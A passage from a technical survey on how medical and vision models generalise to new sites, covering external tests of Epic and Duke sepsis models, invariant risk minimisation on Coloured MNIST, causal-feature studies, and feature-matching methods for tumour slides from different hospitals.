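MetroHealth has the best AUROC and the lowest false-alarm rate among patients without sepsis, yet its PPV is lower than Oregon's. With $s = 0.6$, $f = 0.04$ and $p = 0.018$, only about a fifth of its flagged patients have sepsis. At Oregon's sepsis rate of 6.4%, the same $s$ and $f$ would give a PPV of about one half. A hospital where sepsis is rare can therefore expect a low PPV even from a good model.

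At the same sensitivity, version 2 had PPVs of 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. The improvement is large, but most alerts are still false. If an alert counts as correct when sepsis follows at any time during the stay, staff would handle 4 to 8 alerts for each correct one. If sepsis has to follow within four hours, they would handle 24 to 69. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one reduces the total, but it doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

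Wong and colleagues excluded from these figures patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available, because Epic advises against using version 2's scores in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total.

### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Duke's Sepsis Watch is a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's measurements as a sequence over time. Its developers trained it on Duke University Hospital records from October 2014 to December 2015. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, an Ohio hospital group (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025). The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. At Duke it had been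 0.88 on patients from the original period and 0.94 on later ones, so there was no visible drop in Ohio.

The group's 2024 preprint, Valan, Prakash and colleagues' *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, describes the procedure and reports no retraining, fine-tuning or other change to the model. It discusses local fine-tuning only as something other models need, which requires extra expertise, staff and computing. The evaluation did vary the alert threshold. When each department's threshold was set to give 60% sensitivity, the PPV was between 16% and 24%.

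Here, though, a shared threshold would have worked fairly well. At a threshold of 0.6 on the model's 0-to-1 scale, sensitivity was 84%, 82%, 91% and 86% at the four departments. A fixed model at least keeps its scores on the same scale at every site. But all four departments belong to one organisation, and two have no hospital attached, so this is an easier test than Wong and colleagues' four separate health systems. The preprint doesn't report how well a threshold chosen at Duke would have worked at Summa.

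The result is also limited because the researchers included the Duke team that had built the model, and they ran it on old records. STAT News' *This Ohio Health System Tested an AI Tool to Predict Sepsis* (2025) quotes a researcher named Weissman warning that the data sources are "totally different when they're moved to real time". Summa would still need to build live data feeds and decide who responds to an alert, the same kind of work that took up much of the 8,000 staff hours at Duke. Even so, a model trained at one North Carolina hospital could rank patients well in Ohio five years later, so version 1's poor results do not show that fixed sepsis models fail in general.

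### The effect of definitions and patients

The higher AUROCs do not show that Sepsis Watch is better than version 2. Valan and colleagues used Duke's own definition of sepsis, which requires at least two signs of inflammation, an order for a blood culture and evidence of organ damage, and they looked only at the first 36 hours after arrival in an emergency department. Both choices can change the AUROC considerably.

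Dutta and colleagues measured the first effect directly. They ran one locally trained copy of version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham and scored the same predictions against three official definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | public health surveillance | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |
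| Sepsis-3 | research | 2.9% | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |

Changing the definition of sepsis moved the AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the difference between Michigan and MetroHealth in Wong and colleagues' study. The model did best on SEP-1, although it had trained on Sepsis-3. This may be because the model has more data by the time of onset when a definition places onset later. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) report in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* that small variations within a definition also affect performance.

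The choice of patients matters just as much. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC at Mass General Brigham was 0.92 for patients who went home from the emergency department and 0.75 for those who were admitted. Most people who go home are plainly not septic, so including many of them in a study tends to raise the AUROC. This may explain part of the variation between the four health systems. The median encounter lasted about five hours at MetroHealth and Emory, where version 2 did best, and about a day or more at Michigan and Oregon. Wong and colleagues likewise suspect that the model is better at detecting sepsis already present on arrival than sepsis that begins in hospital.

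The difference between the 0.63 in the 2021 Michigan study and the 0.82 that version 2 achieved there does not measure how much the model improved, because the earlier study covered only admitted patients and used a different definition of sepsis. The comparison of both versions on the same encounters avoids these problems, but it does not show what caused the improvement.

### How much of the gain comes from tuning?

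For version 2, Epic replaced the regression model with trees, changed the sepsis label from billing codes to Sepsis-3, and used a new set of inputs and more recent training data. Any of these changes could have raised the AUROC without local tuning. The new label also favoured version 2 in Wong and colleagues' comparison, because they scored both versions against Sepsis-3, which only version 2 was trained to predict.

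The argument for tuning is that version 2, unlike version 1, did about as well at new hospitals as Epic had reported (0.83 to 0.86 for version 2). Dutta and colleagues suggest that local training may be the reason. Wong and colleagues could not check this by running version 2 without tuning, because all four of their sites had tuned it.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. Its AUROC was 0.86, within the range of the four tuned sites and level with the best of Epic's own figures. At Epic's suggested threshold of 25, it caught 62% of sepsis cases and flagged 12% of patients without sepsis. At the same threshold, the tuned models' results were almost the same at Oregon, worse at Michigan, and clearly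 better at Emory and MetroHealth.

The scoring at Tufts was, if anything, stricter. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score from the eight hours before onset, whereas Wong and colleagues allowed any score before onset. The stricter rule can only lower septic patients' scores, and therefore the AUROC. But Tuttle and colleagues also used a simpler measure of organ failure in their version of Sepsis-3, which could have moved the result either way.

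The untuned model did much worse in a second analysis of the same data. Instead of using one score per patient, Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for the tuned model at Mass General Brigham, with the same eight-hour limit. If tuning caused that difference, its benefit would be large.

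But the two calculations differ in a way that probably explains much of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission, starting two hours in, and averaged them, so their model had to rank patients who had been in hospital for equally long. If a study pools predictions from all hours, a model can also raise its AUROC by giving higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins. At Tufts, 72% of cases began within the first 12 hours.

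| Study | Model | Local tuning | Definition of sepsis | AUROC per patient or encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 Michigan study | Epic version 1 | no | surveillance criteria and diagnosis codes | 0.63 |
| Wong and colleagues | Epic version 1 | no | Sepsis-3 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Wong and colleagues | Epic version 2 | yes | Sepsis-3 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Epic version 2 | yes | Sepsis-3 | 0.89 |
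| Tuttle and colleagues | Epic version 2 | no | Sepsis-3, simpler organ-failure score | 0.86 |
| Valan and colleagues | Sepsis Watch | none described | Duke's own | 0.91–0.96 |

Better labels and inputs probably produced much of version 2's gain, with tuning adding some more. Tuttle and colleagues expect that adjusting the model to Tufts' data would improve it. The size of that improvement is unknown. It could be too small to matter, or large enough to account for the difference between Oregon's false-alarm rate and MetroHealth's.

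A hospital group could find out whether tuning helps by running tuned and untuned copies of version 2 silently on the same patients for a few months, with one definition of sepsis and one scoring rule. Researchers have made such controlled comparisons for other medical models, including those for chest X-rays. Tuning a sepsis model takes fairly little work once software produces the labels, and the hospital would have to collect labelled cases anyway to set its threshold, so even a modest gain might justify it.

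## Coloured digits and invariant risk minimisation

A developer who knows that antibiotic orders are a risky input for a sepsis model can delete them. Developers cannot pick out and delete risky pixels in an image the same way, so researchers have looked for methods that find spurious features by comparing environments. The best known is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), and its standard test is a set of coloured handwritten digits. IRM passes this test when researchers use the test environment to choose its settings, but on real data it has rarely beaten pooled training.

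### Invariant causal prediction

IRM grew out of a statistical method for data whose inputs are separate, named variables. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a property of causes. Suppose the label $Y$ depends on a set $S^*$ of direct causes:

$$Y^e = \mu + \gamma\cdot X^e_{S^*} + \varepsilon^e$$

Here the noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of the causes and has the same distribution in every environment. A new environment may change any of the inputs, including the causes. As long as it does not change how $Y$ arises from its causes, a predictor that uses exactly those causes makes errors equal to the noise, so its errors have the same distribution everywhere. A predictor that leaves out a cause, or uses a consequence of $Y$, generally lacks this property.

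Invariant causal prediction runs this argument backwards. It goes through every subset of the inputs and looks for those whose errors have the same distribution in all environments. The faster of its two versions works as follows:

1. Fit one linear regression of $Y$ on the subset, using the pooled data.
2. Compare the errors in each environment with those in the others, using a t-test for the mean and an F-test for the variance.
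3. Reject the subset if either differs significantly.
4. Output only the inputs that appear in every surviving subset.

If the tests have a 5% error rate, the set of true causes survives with a probability of at least 95%. When it survives, the output contains only true causes, because an input must be in every surviving subset to be included. The method therefore outputs a false cause at most 5% of the time. This holds even if nobody knows what differs between the environments, but it requires that no environment interferes with $Y$ directly.

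The price is that the method often outputs nothing. Take the example from Arjovsky's thesis, with its cause $X_1$ and its consequence $X_2$, whose link to $Y$ has the strength $\beta_e$. With plenty of data, the four subsets have these error variances:

| Inputs used | Error variance at $\beta_e = 10$ | Error variance at $\beta_e = 20$ | Survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 | yes |
| $X_1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
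| $X_2$ | 0.33 | 0.08 | no |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.29 | 0.08 | no |

The method correctly rejects both subsets that contain $X_2$, even though they have the smallest errors. But the empty subset survives along with $\{X_1\}$, because $Y$ has the same distribution in both environments. As a result, no input appears in every surviving subset. If the variance of $X_1$ were 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, the variance of $Y$ would be 2 and 5, the empty subset would fail, and the method would output $X_1$. The training environments therefore have to differ in the causes as well as the spurious features.

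The number of subsets also doubles with every extra input, so 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets. The approach fails in principle for images, because no single pixel causes the label. The relevant variables are features such as the shape of a digit, which a model first has to extract from the pixels.

### How to build Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, set out to extend the idea to such data. For their main test they used MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and made three environments from it:

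1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. Copy the final label into a colour code, and flip the code with a probability of 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

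A rule that uses only shape, and recognises every digit, is correct whenever step 2 did not flip the label, and a rule that uses only colour is correct whenever step 3 did not flip the code.

| Environment | Colour flips | Accuracy by shape | Accuracy by colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 20% | 75% | 80% |
| Training 2 | 10% | 75% | 90% |
| Test | 90% | 75% | 10% |

Across the two training environments, colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of images and shape for 75%. Using both would not change a model's decisions, because colour is more often right when the two disagree. Colour is right and shape wrong for 21% of the training images ($0.25 \times 0.85$), while shape is right and colour wrong for 11% ($0.75 \times 0.15$). Pooled training therefore produces a model that decides by colour, and that model is wrong on 90% of images in the test environment.

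The label noise in step 2 is essential because without it, shape would predict the label every time and pooled training would be much less likely to rely on colour. The reversal at test is an extreme choice. Colour predicts the label better than shape at any new site where it flips less than 25% of the time, so the pooled model would do better at a site that resembles the training environments.

### The two-level objective

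IRM splits a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the image into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. It looks for a representation on which one classifier is the best possible in every training environment at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}\, R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

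The outer level minimises the total risk over the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$. The inner level requires that, in each environment, no other classifier on the same features would have lower risk. For the usual loss functions, this means that the average label for a given value of the features must be the same in every environment.

Colour violates the constraint because a red digit has label 1 with probability 80% in the first training environment and 90% in the second, so the best classifier differs between them. Shape satisfies it, since a digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 with probability 75% in both. A representation that discards everything also satisfies the constraint, but its predictions are no better than guessing, so the outer level rules it out.

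Solving this directly is very hard, because every candidate representation requires a separate search for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1. They fixed the classifier as multiplication by $w = 1$, so that $\Phi$ itself outputs the prediction, and trained $\Phi$ to minimise

$$\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \left[\, R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\left(\left.\frac{\partial R^e(w\cdot\Phi)}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\,\right]$$

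The derivative shows whether an environment's risk would fall if all of the model's scores became slightly larger or smaller. It is zero when $w = 1$ is the best multiplier for that environment. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much invariance counts relative to accuracy, and $\lambda = 0$ gives pooled training.

The calculation is easy to do by hand for Coloured MNIST if the labels are −1 and +1 and the loss is half the squared error. The best rule using only colour gives red digits a score of +0.7 and green digits −0.7, while the best rule using only shape gives each digit either +0.5 or −0.5.

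| Rule | Risk, training 1 | Risk, training 2 | Derivative, training 1 | Derivative, training 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, ±0.7 | 0.325 | 0.185 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Shape, ±0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The colour scores are too confident for the first environment and too cautious for the second. The objective is $0.51 + 0.0098\lambda$ for the colour rule and 0.75 for the shape rule, so the shape rule has the lower objective only when $\lambda$ is above about 24. Nothing in the training data indicates that $\lambda$ should be this large.

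Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on the task and reported these accuracies, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

The pooled network's 87.4% accuracy is higher than colour alone can produce, so the network must also have memorised some of the noisy training labels. IRM came within about six percentage points of a network that had no access to colour, even though its training did not specify colour as the feature to ignore.

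### Settings chosen on the test environment

The comparison between IRM and pooled training was unfair. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment, but picked the settings for pooled training arbitrarily.

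Kamath and colleagues ran both methods 100 times with random settings. IRM usually had the lower test loss, so its advantage did not come only from the selection. But when they picked the IRM network that did best on the training objective, its test loss was clearly worse than that of a predictor that always outputs 0. A hospital that buys a model for a new site also has to choose by training performance, because it has no test environment to tune on.

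The result also depends on the optimisation procedure. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a rerun in which IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 in both the training and test environments, the same as giving every image a 50% probability. With another optimiser, the training loss fell to 0.62 but the test loss stayed at 0.69. An oracle model had a test loss of 0.58 and pooled training had 1.44, so IRM had avoided the harm from colour but learned almost nothing from shape.

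One way to avoid the tuning problem is to select models by a measure of invariance that can be computed from the training environments alone. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that selecting models by a measure of conditional independence worked better than the usual practice of selecting them by validation accuracy. Model selection affects every method in the field and is discussed further in the section on DomainBed.

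### A spurious rule with zero penalty

Even with perfect tuning and unlimited data, IRMv1 can produce the wrong predictor because its penalty is weaker than the original constraint. The constraint requires the average label at each value of the features to be the same in every environment, while the penalty only tests whether multiplying all scores by the same number would reduce the loss in any environment.

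Kamath and colleagues demonstrate the gap with a simplified Coloured MNIST that has only two inputs, shape and colour, each with the value −1 or +1. Shape is now wrong 10% of the time, and colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Let $a$ be the size of the score when shape and colour agree and $b$ its size when they disagree, with shape deciding the sign. If colour is wrong with probability $\beta$, the derivative is zero when

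$$a^2(0.9 - 0.8\beta) + b^2(0.1 + 0.8\beta) = a(0.9 - \beta) + b(\beta - 0.1)$$

This holds at every $\beta$ only if the terms containing $\beta$ cancel, which requires $0.8(a^2 - b^2) = a - b$. The solutions are $a = b$, where the score does not depend on colour, and $a + b = 1.25$, where it does. The remaining terms then fix the exact values of $a$ and $b$. IRM with the simplified penalty selects the second solution because its training loss is lower.

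| Predictor | Score when they agree | Score when they disagree | Training losses | Loss with colour wrong 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the full constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the simplified penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The simplified penalty leads to a predictor that depends on colour more than the pooled one does. A higher $\lambda$ makes this worse, and more training environments of the same kind do not help, because the false solution has zero penalty in all of them. All three predictors classify every image the same way, since shape decides the sign. The penalty distorts the predicted probabilities, so it would affect a hospital that acts on those probabilities more than one that only needs a yes or no.

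In experiments with real images and neural networks, the failure was milder. IRMv1 and pooled training had about the same test loss when the network received the digit and its colour mixed together. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer when the network processed them separately.

Sampling noise causes a further problem. The exact constraint has a useful solution when the colour flip rates are 10%, 20% and 30% and the label noise is 25%. But when Kamath and colleagues shifted these rates by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample would, the only solution they found under the linear form of the constraint was to output 0 every time. The penalty is less sensitive to these shifts as long as $\lambda$ is not too large, so $\lambda$ has to be high enough to rule out colour and low enough to allow for sampling noise.

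### How many environments does IRM need?

Coloured MNIST has one spurious feature and two training environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a model with more spurious features, which they call environmental features. The label is −1 or +1, and each feature follows a normal distribution whose mean depends on the label. This dependence varies between environments for the $d_e$ environmental features but not for the invariant ones. The observed input is some function of all the features, and there is unlimited data from each of the $E$ training environments.

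If that function is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when $E > d_e$. When $E \le d_e$, the predictor with the lowest objective value uses environmental features. To see why, suppose that at two hospitals, scans of ill and healthy patients differ in brightness and contrast, and that both measures have a variance of 1 within each group.

| Average for ill patients (healthy patients have the opposite sign) | Brightness | Contrast | Sum |
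|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Hospital B | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Hospital C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Brightness and contrast are each linked to illness differently at hospitals A and B, but their sum has the same link at both. IRM trained on these two hospitals therefore treats the sum as invariant, and uses it because it lowers the risk. At a new hospital where the scanner reverses both links, the sum's link would reverse too. When hospital C is added to the training data, the sum no longer has the same link at every hospital, and neither does any other combination of the two measures. Each extra environment removes one such coincidence, so a thousand environmental features would require more than a thousand hospitals.

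Arjovsky and colleagues also proved a result for linear models in which the number of environments required grows with the size of the model. They called this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that the requirement is unavoidable in their linear model unless the environments happen to line up in an unusual way.

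The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball around the typical environmental features of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of its examples. They then construct a predictor that is identical to the ideal invariant one, which uses only invariant features, inside the balls and to the pooled one, which uses all features, everywhere else. Its penalty is close to zero because so few training examples lie outside the balls. With 1,000 environmental features and a moderate ball size, the theorem's bound on their share is below one in 30 trillion.

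If a new site's environmental features are far enough from those of the training sites, almost every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like one trained without IRM. If the spurious links also reverse strongly enough there, it is wrong more than 97% of the time. Yet no realistic amount of training data could distinguish it from the ideal predictor.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training a neural network would produce it. The network would have to learn an odd rule that changes abruptly at the edge of the training data. The theorem does mean that a low value of the IRM objective doesn't guarantee good performance at a distant site, which is the situation IRM was designed for. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several variants of IRM, including those that penalise differences in risk between environments, which the section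 on camera traps covers.

### Changes to the objective

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, whose impossibility theorem the opening section described, addresses another weakness of IRM. Suppose that shape determines the label without any noise. A rule based on shape alone then makes no errors in any training environment, and neither does a rule that adds a contribution from colour too small to change any training decision. Both satisfy IRM's constraint, since no environment can improve on zero errors. But at a new site where colour varies more strongly, the colour contribution can change decisions. The paper adds an information bottleneck, a term that favours representations carrying less information. Dropping colour reduces the information without adding errors, so shape alone scores better on the combined objective. The proof covers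 linear classification, and it still needs limits on how far the new site may differ.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* proposes a method called MRI, which reverses IRM's condition. It requires the average output for a given label to be the same in every environment, rather than the average label for a given output. On Coloured MNIST, the better version of MRI had a test loss of 0.64, about halfway between guessing (0.69) and the oracle (0.58). On a second version of the task, it came closer to the oracle, with a loss of 0.29 against 0.24.

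Arjovsky and colleagues had already noted that methods which match outputs for each label could solve Coloured MNIST as well as IRM, because the mix of digits is the same in all three environments. They expected such methods to fail if that mix changed. A good result on Coloured MNIST is therefore weak evidence that MRI will work at real sites, where the mix of patients or animals usually does change.

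On real data sets, the TCRI method had similar average accuracy to its competitors and the highest accuracy in the worst environment. We would expect this from a predictor that drops unstable features, because it loses some accuracy at easy sites and gains some at hard ones.

### Causal features on real data

Arjovsky and colleagues did not expect IRM to help everywhere. When people label photographs by looking at them, the relation between image and label is often the same in all environments, so pooled training has a good chance of working. They thought invariance would be more useful when the label comes from something other than the input, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray. Most predictions from health records and surveys are of this kind.

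Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the underlying idea on 16 such tasks, including diabetes, hospital readmission, income and voting. They sorted each task's inputs using published research and expert advice. "Causal" inputs almost certainly influence the label, and the label is unlikely to influence them. "Arguably causal" inputs include these and any others that plausibly influence the label. In the diabetes task, education is causal, while obesity is only arguably causal because treatment for diabetes can also lead to weight gain. High blood pressure is anti-causal, meaning it is a consequence of diabetes.

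They trained 42,000 models, chose among them by accuracy in the training environments, and tested them in new ones. In all 16 tasks, models that used every input were at least as accurate in the new environments as models that used only causal or arguably causal ones, within the margin of error. The drop in accuracy from old to new environments was not smaller for causal models, except in one task where the causal model simply predicted the more common outcome. Adding anti-causal inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks that had such inputs.

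The methods that look for invariance automatically did no better. In the eight tasks with enough training environments, neither IRM nor its information-bottleneck version beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction identified any causes in only one of six tasks. Another learner was more successful at finding causes, though not at prediction. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) reports that its invariance-based method picked more causal inputs than the ordinary version in four of six data sets from the same collection.

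For two intensive-care tasks, Nastl and Hardt classified only 5 of 7,491 inputs as causal, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the causal models mostly predicted the majority label. The theory guarantees a stable relation only for the complete set of direct causes, and no survey or hospital record contains all of them.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, make this objection using the study's data. In three tasks with especially large gaps, many of the inputs marked as causal had the most unstable relation to the label, while many non-causal inputs were almost perfectly stable. They conclude that either the inputs were marked incorrectly or there were unmeasured causes, so the study did not test the theory under the theory's assumptions.

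They also give an artificial example in which the causal model can be more accurate. The label is $y = ax + s\,(b\cdot r) + \text{noise}$, where $x$ is the cause, $r$ stands for the non-causal inputs, and $s$ is 1 in training but can change at a new site. The model with all inputs is still better at a new site where $s = 1$, but the causal model is better where $s = -1$. If $x$ and $r$ are independent and have mean zero, then apart from noise the causal model's error is $s\,(b\cdot r)$ and the other model's is $(s-1)(b\cdot r)$. The causal model is therefore more accurate only when $s$ is below one half, which means the non-causal link has lost more than half the strength it had in training.

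*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al., 2024) similarly concludes that a data set is a suitable test for causal methods only if its spurious links reverse or weaken enough in the new environment. Coloured MNIST meets this condition by design. The 16 tasks of Nastl and Hardt apparently do not, and they are closer to what a hospital or government agency would encounter. Machlanski and colleagues may be right about the theory, but their objection does not help someone who has to choose inputs today. If experts with access to the literature cannot identify a stable set of causes, a hospital's data team is unlikely to do better, so using all inputs is the sensible default unless there is a specific reason to distrust one.

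### Local data to decide which features to trust

An invariant predictor ignores information that could be useful at a particular site. In the Coloured MNIST test environment, the colour rule is wrong 90% of the time, so a model that reversed it would be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for a model that used shape. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes using the invariant predictor to learn how the spurious features behave at a new site without labels from that site.

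The same principle corrected the estimates for coughing patients in the opening section. Suppose the shape rule outputs 1 for 30% of the new site's unlabelled red digits. If a share $q$ of these digits truly has label 1, the rule should output 1 for a share of $0.75q + 0.25(1-q)$. Setting this equal to 0.30 gives $q = 0.1$, so red now indicates label 0. The calculation assumes that the shape rule has the same error rates as in training and that its errors are unrelated to colour once the label is known. It also needs data from the new site, which makes the problem one of domain adaptation.

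A site with a few labels has more options. Invariance methods often do worse than pooled training, and Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* The training environments rarely reveal which features are invariant, and a predictor restricted to those features may perform poorly at the new site. They therefore start with a list of feature sets that might be invariant. In their example, a model predicts skin cancer from two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms. One group of symptoms depends on skin tone, which differs at the new site, and nobody knows whether the other has changed. The candidates are the causes alone and the causes with the second group of symptoms.

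The procedure trains one linear model per candidate on the plentiful data from elsewhere. It then uses half of the local labels to discard models that are far from one trained only on local data, and the other half to combine and narrow down the rest. Discarding the distant models protects the site against ending up with a model much worse than the locally trained one.

This takes on the order of $\log M / \Delta$ labels from the new site, where $M$ is the number of candidates and $\Delta$ is the difference in error there between the best candidate and the others. For 8 candidates and a difference of 0.01 in squared error, that is about 200 labels, ignoring constant factors. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the local labels can require on the order of $\log M/\Delta^2$, or about 20,000. Kostin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can reliably find the best candidate with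 substantially fewer than $\log M/\Delta$ labels. In linear causal models, larger shifts produce larger differences between the candidates, so sites that differ more from the training environments need fewer labels.

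## Tumour slides from different hospitals: matching features and imitating the shift

To find out whether breast cancer has spread, pathologists look at thin slices of lymph node under a microscope. The laboratory stains the tissue, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The shades depend on the laboratory's procedure and its scanner. Experts therefore know the main spurious feature of slides in advance, because colour differs between hospitals for reasons unrelated to cancer, whereas they struggle to identify which inputs in health records are stable across sites. This makes slides a good test of whether general-purpose methods can discover such a feature without help, and of how much knowing it beforehand helps.

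### The Camelyon17 task

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected ten data sets with distribution shifts that occur in practice. One of them, Camelyon17, has ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. Pathologists outlined the tumours by hand, and the researchers cut the slides into about 450,000 patches of 96 by 96 pixels. A model has to predict whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. The answer is yes for half the patches in each part of the data, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

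| Part of the data | Slides | Patches | Accuracy of pooled training (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 30, from three hospitals | 302,436 | |
| Familiar hospitals | the same 30 | 33,560 | 93.2% (5.2) |
| Validation | 10, from a fourth hospital | 34,904 | 84.9% (3.1) |
| Test | 10, from a fifth hospital | 85,054 | 70.3% (6.4) |

The standard deviations come from ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. Runs with similar accuracy at the fourth hospital could differ widely in accuracy at the fifth. Some of the ten networks transferred well, but a developer without labels from the fifth hospital could not have told which ones. Choosing settings by accuracy at the familiar hospitals raised accuracy there to 98.7% but lowered it to 65.8% at the fifth hospital.

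The test is hard because Koh and colleagues picked the fifth hospital for its visually distinctive slides. To check that these slides were not inherently difficult, they moved one of the ten, with its tumours outlined by a pathologist, into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, although it varied even more between runs. Any method that avoids local data should be compared with this gain of about 12 percentage points from a single slide.

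### The Ben-David bound

One family of methods tries to make a network's features look the same whichever hospital a patch comes from. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, describe the aim as removing all information about the environment from the features. The usual justification is a bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. It concerns one old environment $S$, one new environment $T$, and yes-or-no labels. For every classifier $f$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$,

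$$R^T(f) \;\le\; R^S(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + J$$

The middle term is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, between how often the two disagree in $S$ and how often they disagree in $T$. The last term, $J$, is the lowest total error, $R^S + R^T$, that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach.

The proof is short. Let $f^*$ be the classifier that reaches $J$.

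1. When $f$ is wrong at the new site, either $f^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. So $R^T(f)$ is at most $R^T(f^*)$ plus their disagreement rate in $T$.
2. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in $S$ by at most the middle term.
3. When the two disagree in $S$, one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most $R^S(f) + R^S(f^*)$.

The bound is the sum of these terms. If a model's error rate at the old hospital is 5%, the middle term is 10% and $J$ is 2%, then its error rate at the new hospital is at most 17%.

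*A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) explains that feature matching aims to reduce the first two terms. Labels from the old site are enough to measure the first. The standard way to estimate the second, described in *DIRL* (2020), a paper on moving robots from simulation to the real world, is to train a classifier to tell the two environments apart. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the divergence. Nobody can measure $J$ without labels from the new site, so researchers usually assume that it is small. Tian's *Lecture 2* (2024) presents a version of the bound for a model trained on a finite sample, with an extra term that shrinks as the old site supplies more examples. The terms for the difference between the sites stay the same.

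The bound was made for domain adaptation. In domain generalisation, developers can only match the training hospitals to one another, and the bound does not guarantee that features which look alike at three hospitals will look the same at a fourth.

### CORAL, MMD and adversarial training

The methods add a penalty with weight $\lambda$ to the pooled loss, much as IRM does. They differ in how they measure the mismatch. Let $z = \Phi(x)$ be the features of a patch, usually the activations in the network's last layer.

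CORAL (correlation alignment) compares means and covariances. If the features have mean $\mu_e$ and covariance matrix $C_e$ at hospital $e$, the penalty for two hospitals is, up to scaling,

$$\lVert \mu_e - \mu_{e'} \rVert^2 + \lVert C_e - C_{e'} \rVert_F^2$$

where the second part adds up the squared differences between matching entries of the two matrices. CORAL cannot detect any other difference. Suppose a feature is always −1 or +1 at one hospital, with equal probability, and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 at another. The penalty is zero, although the distributions look nothing alike.

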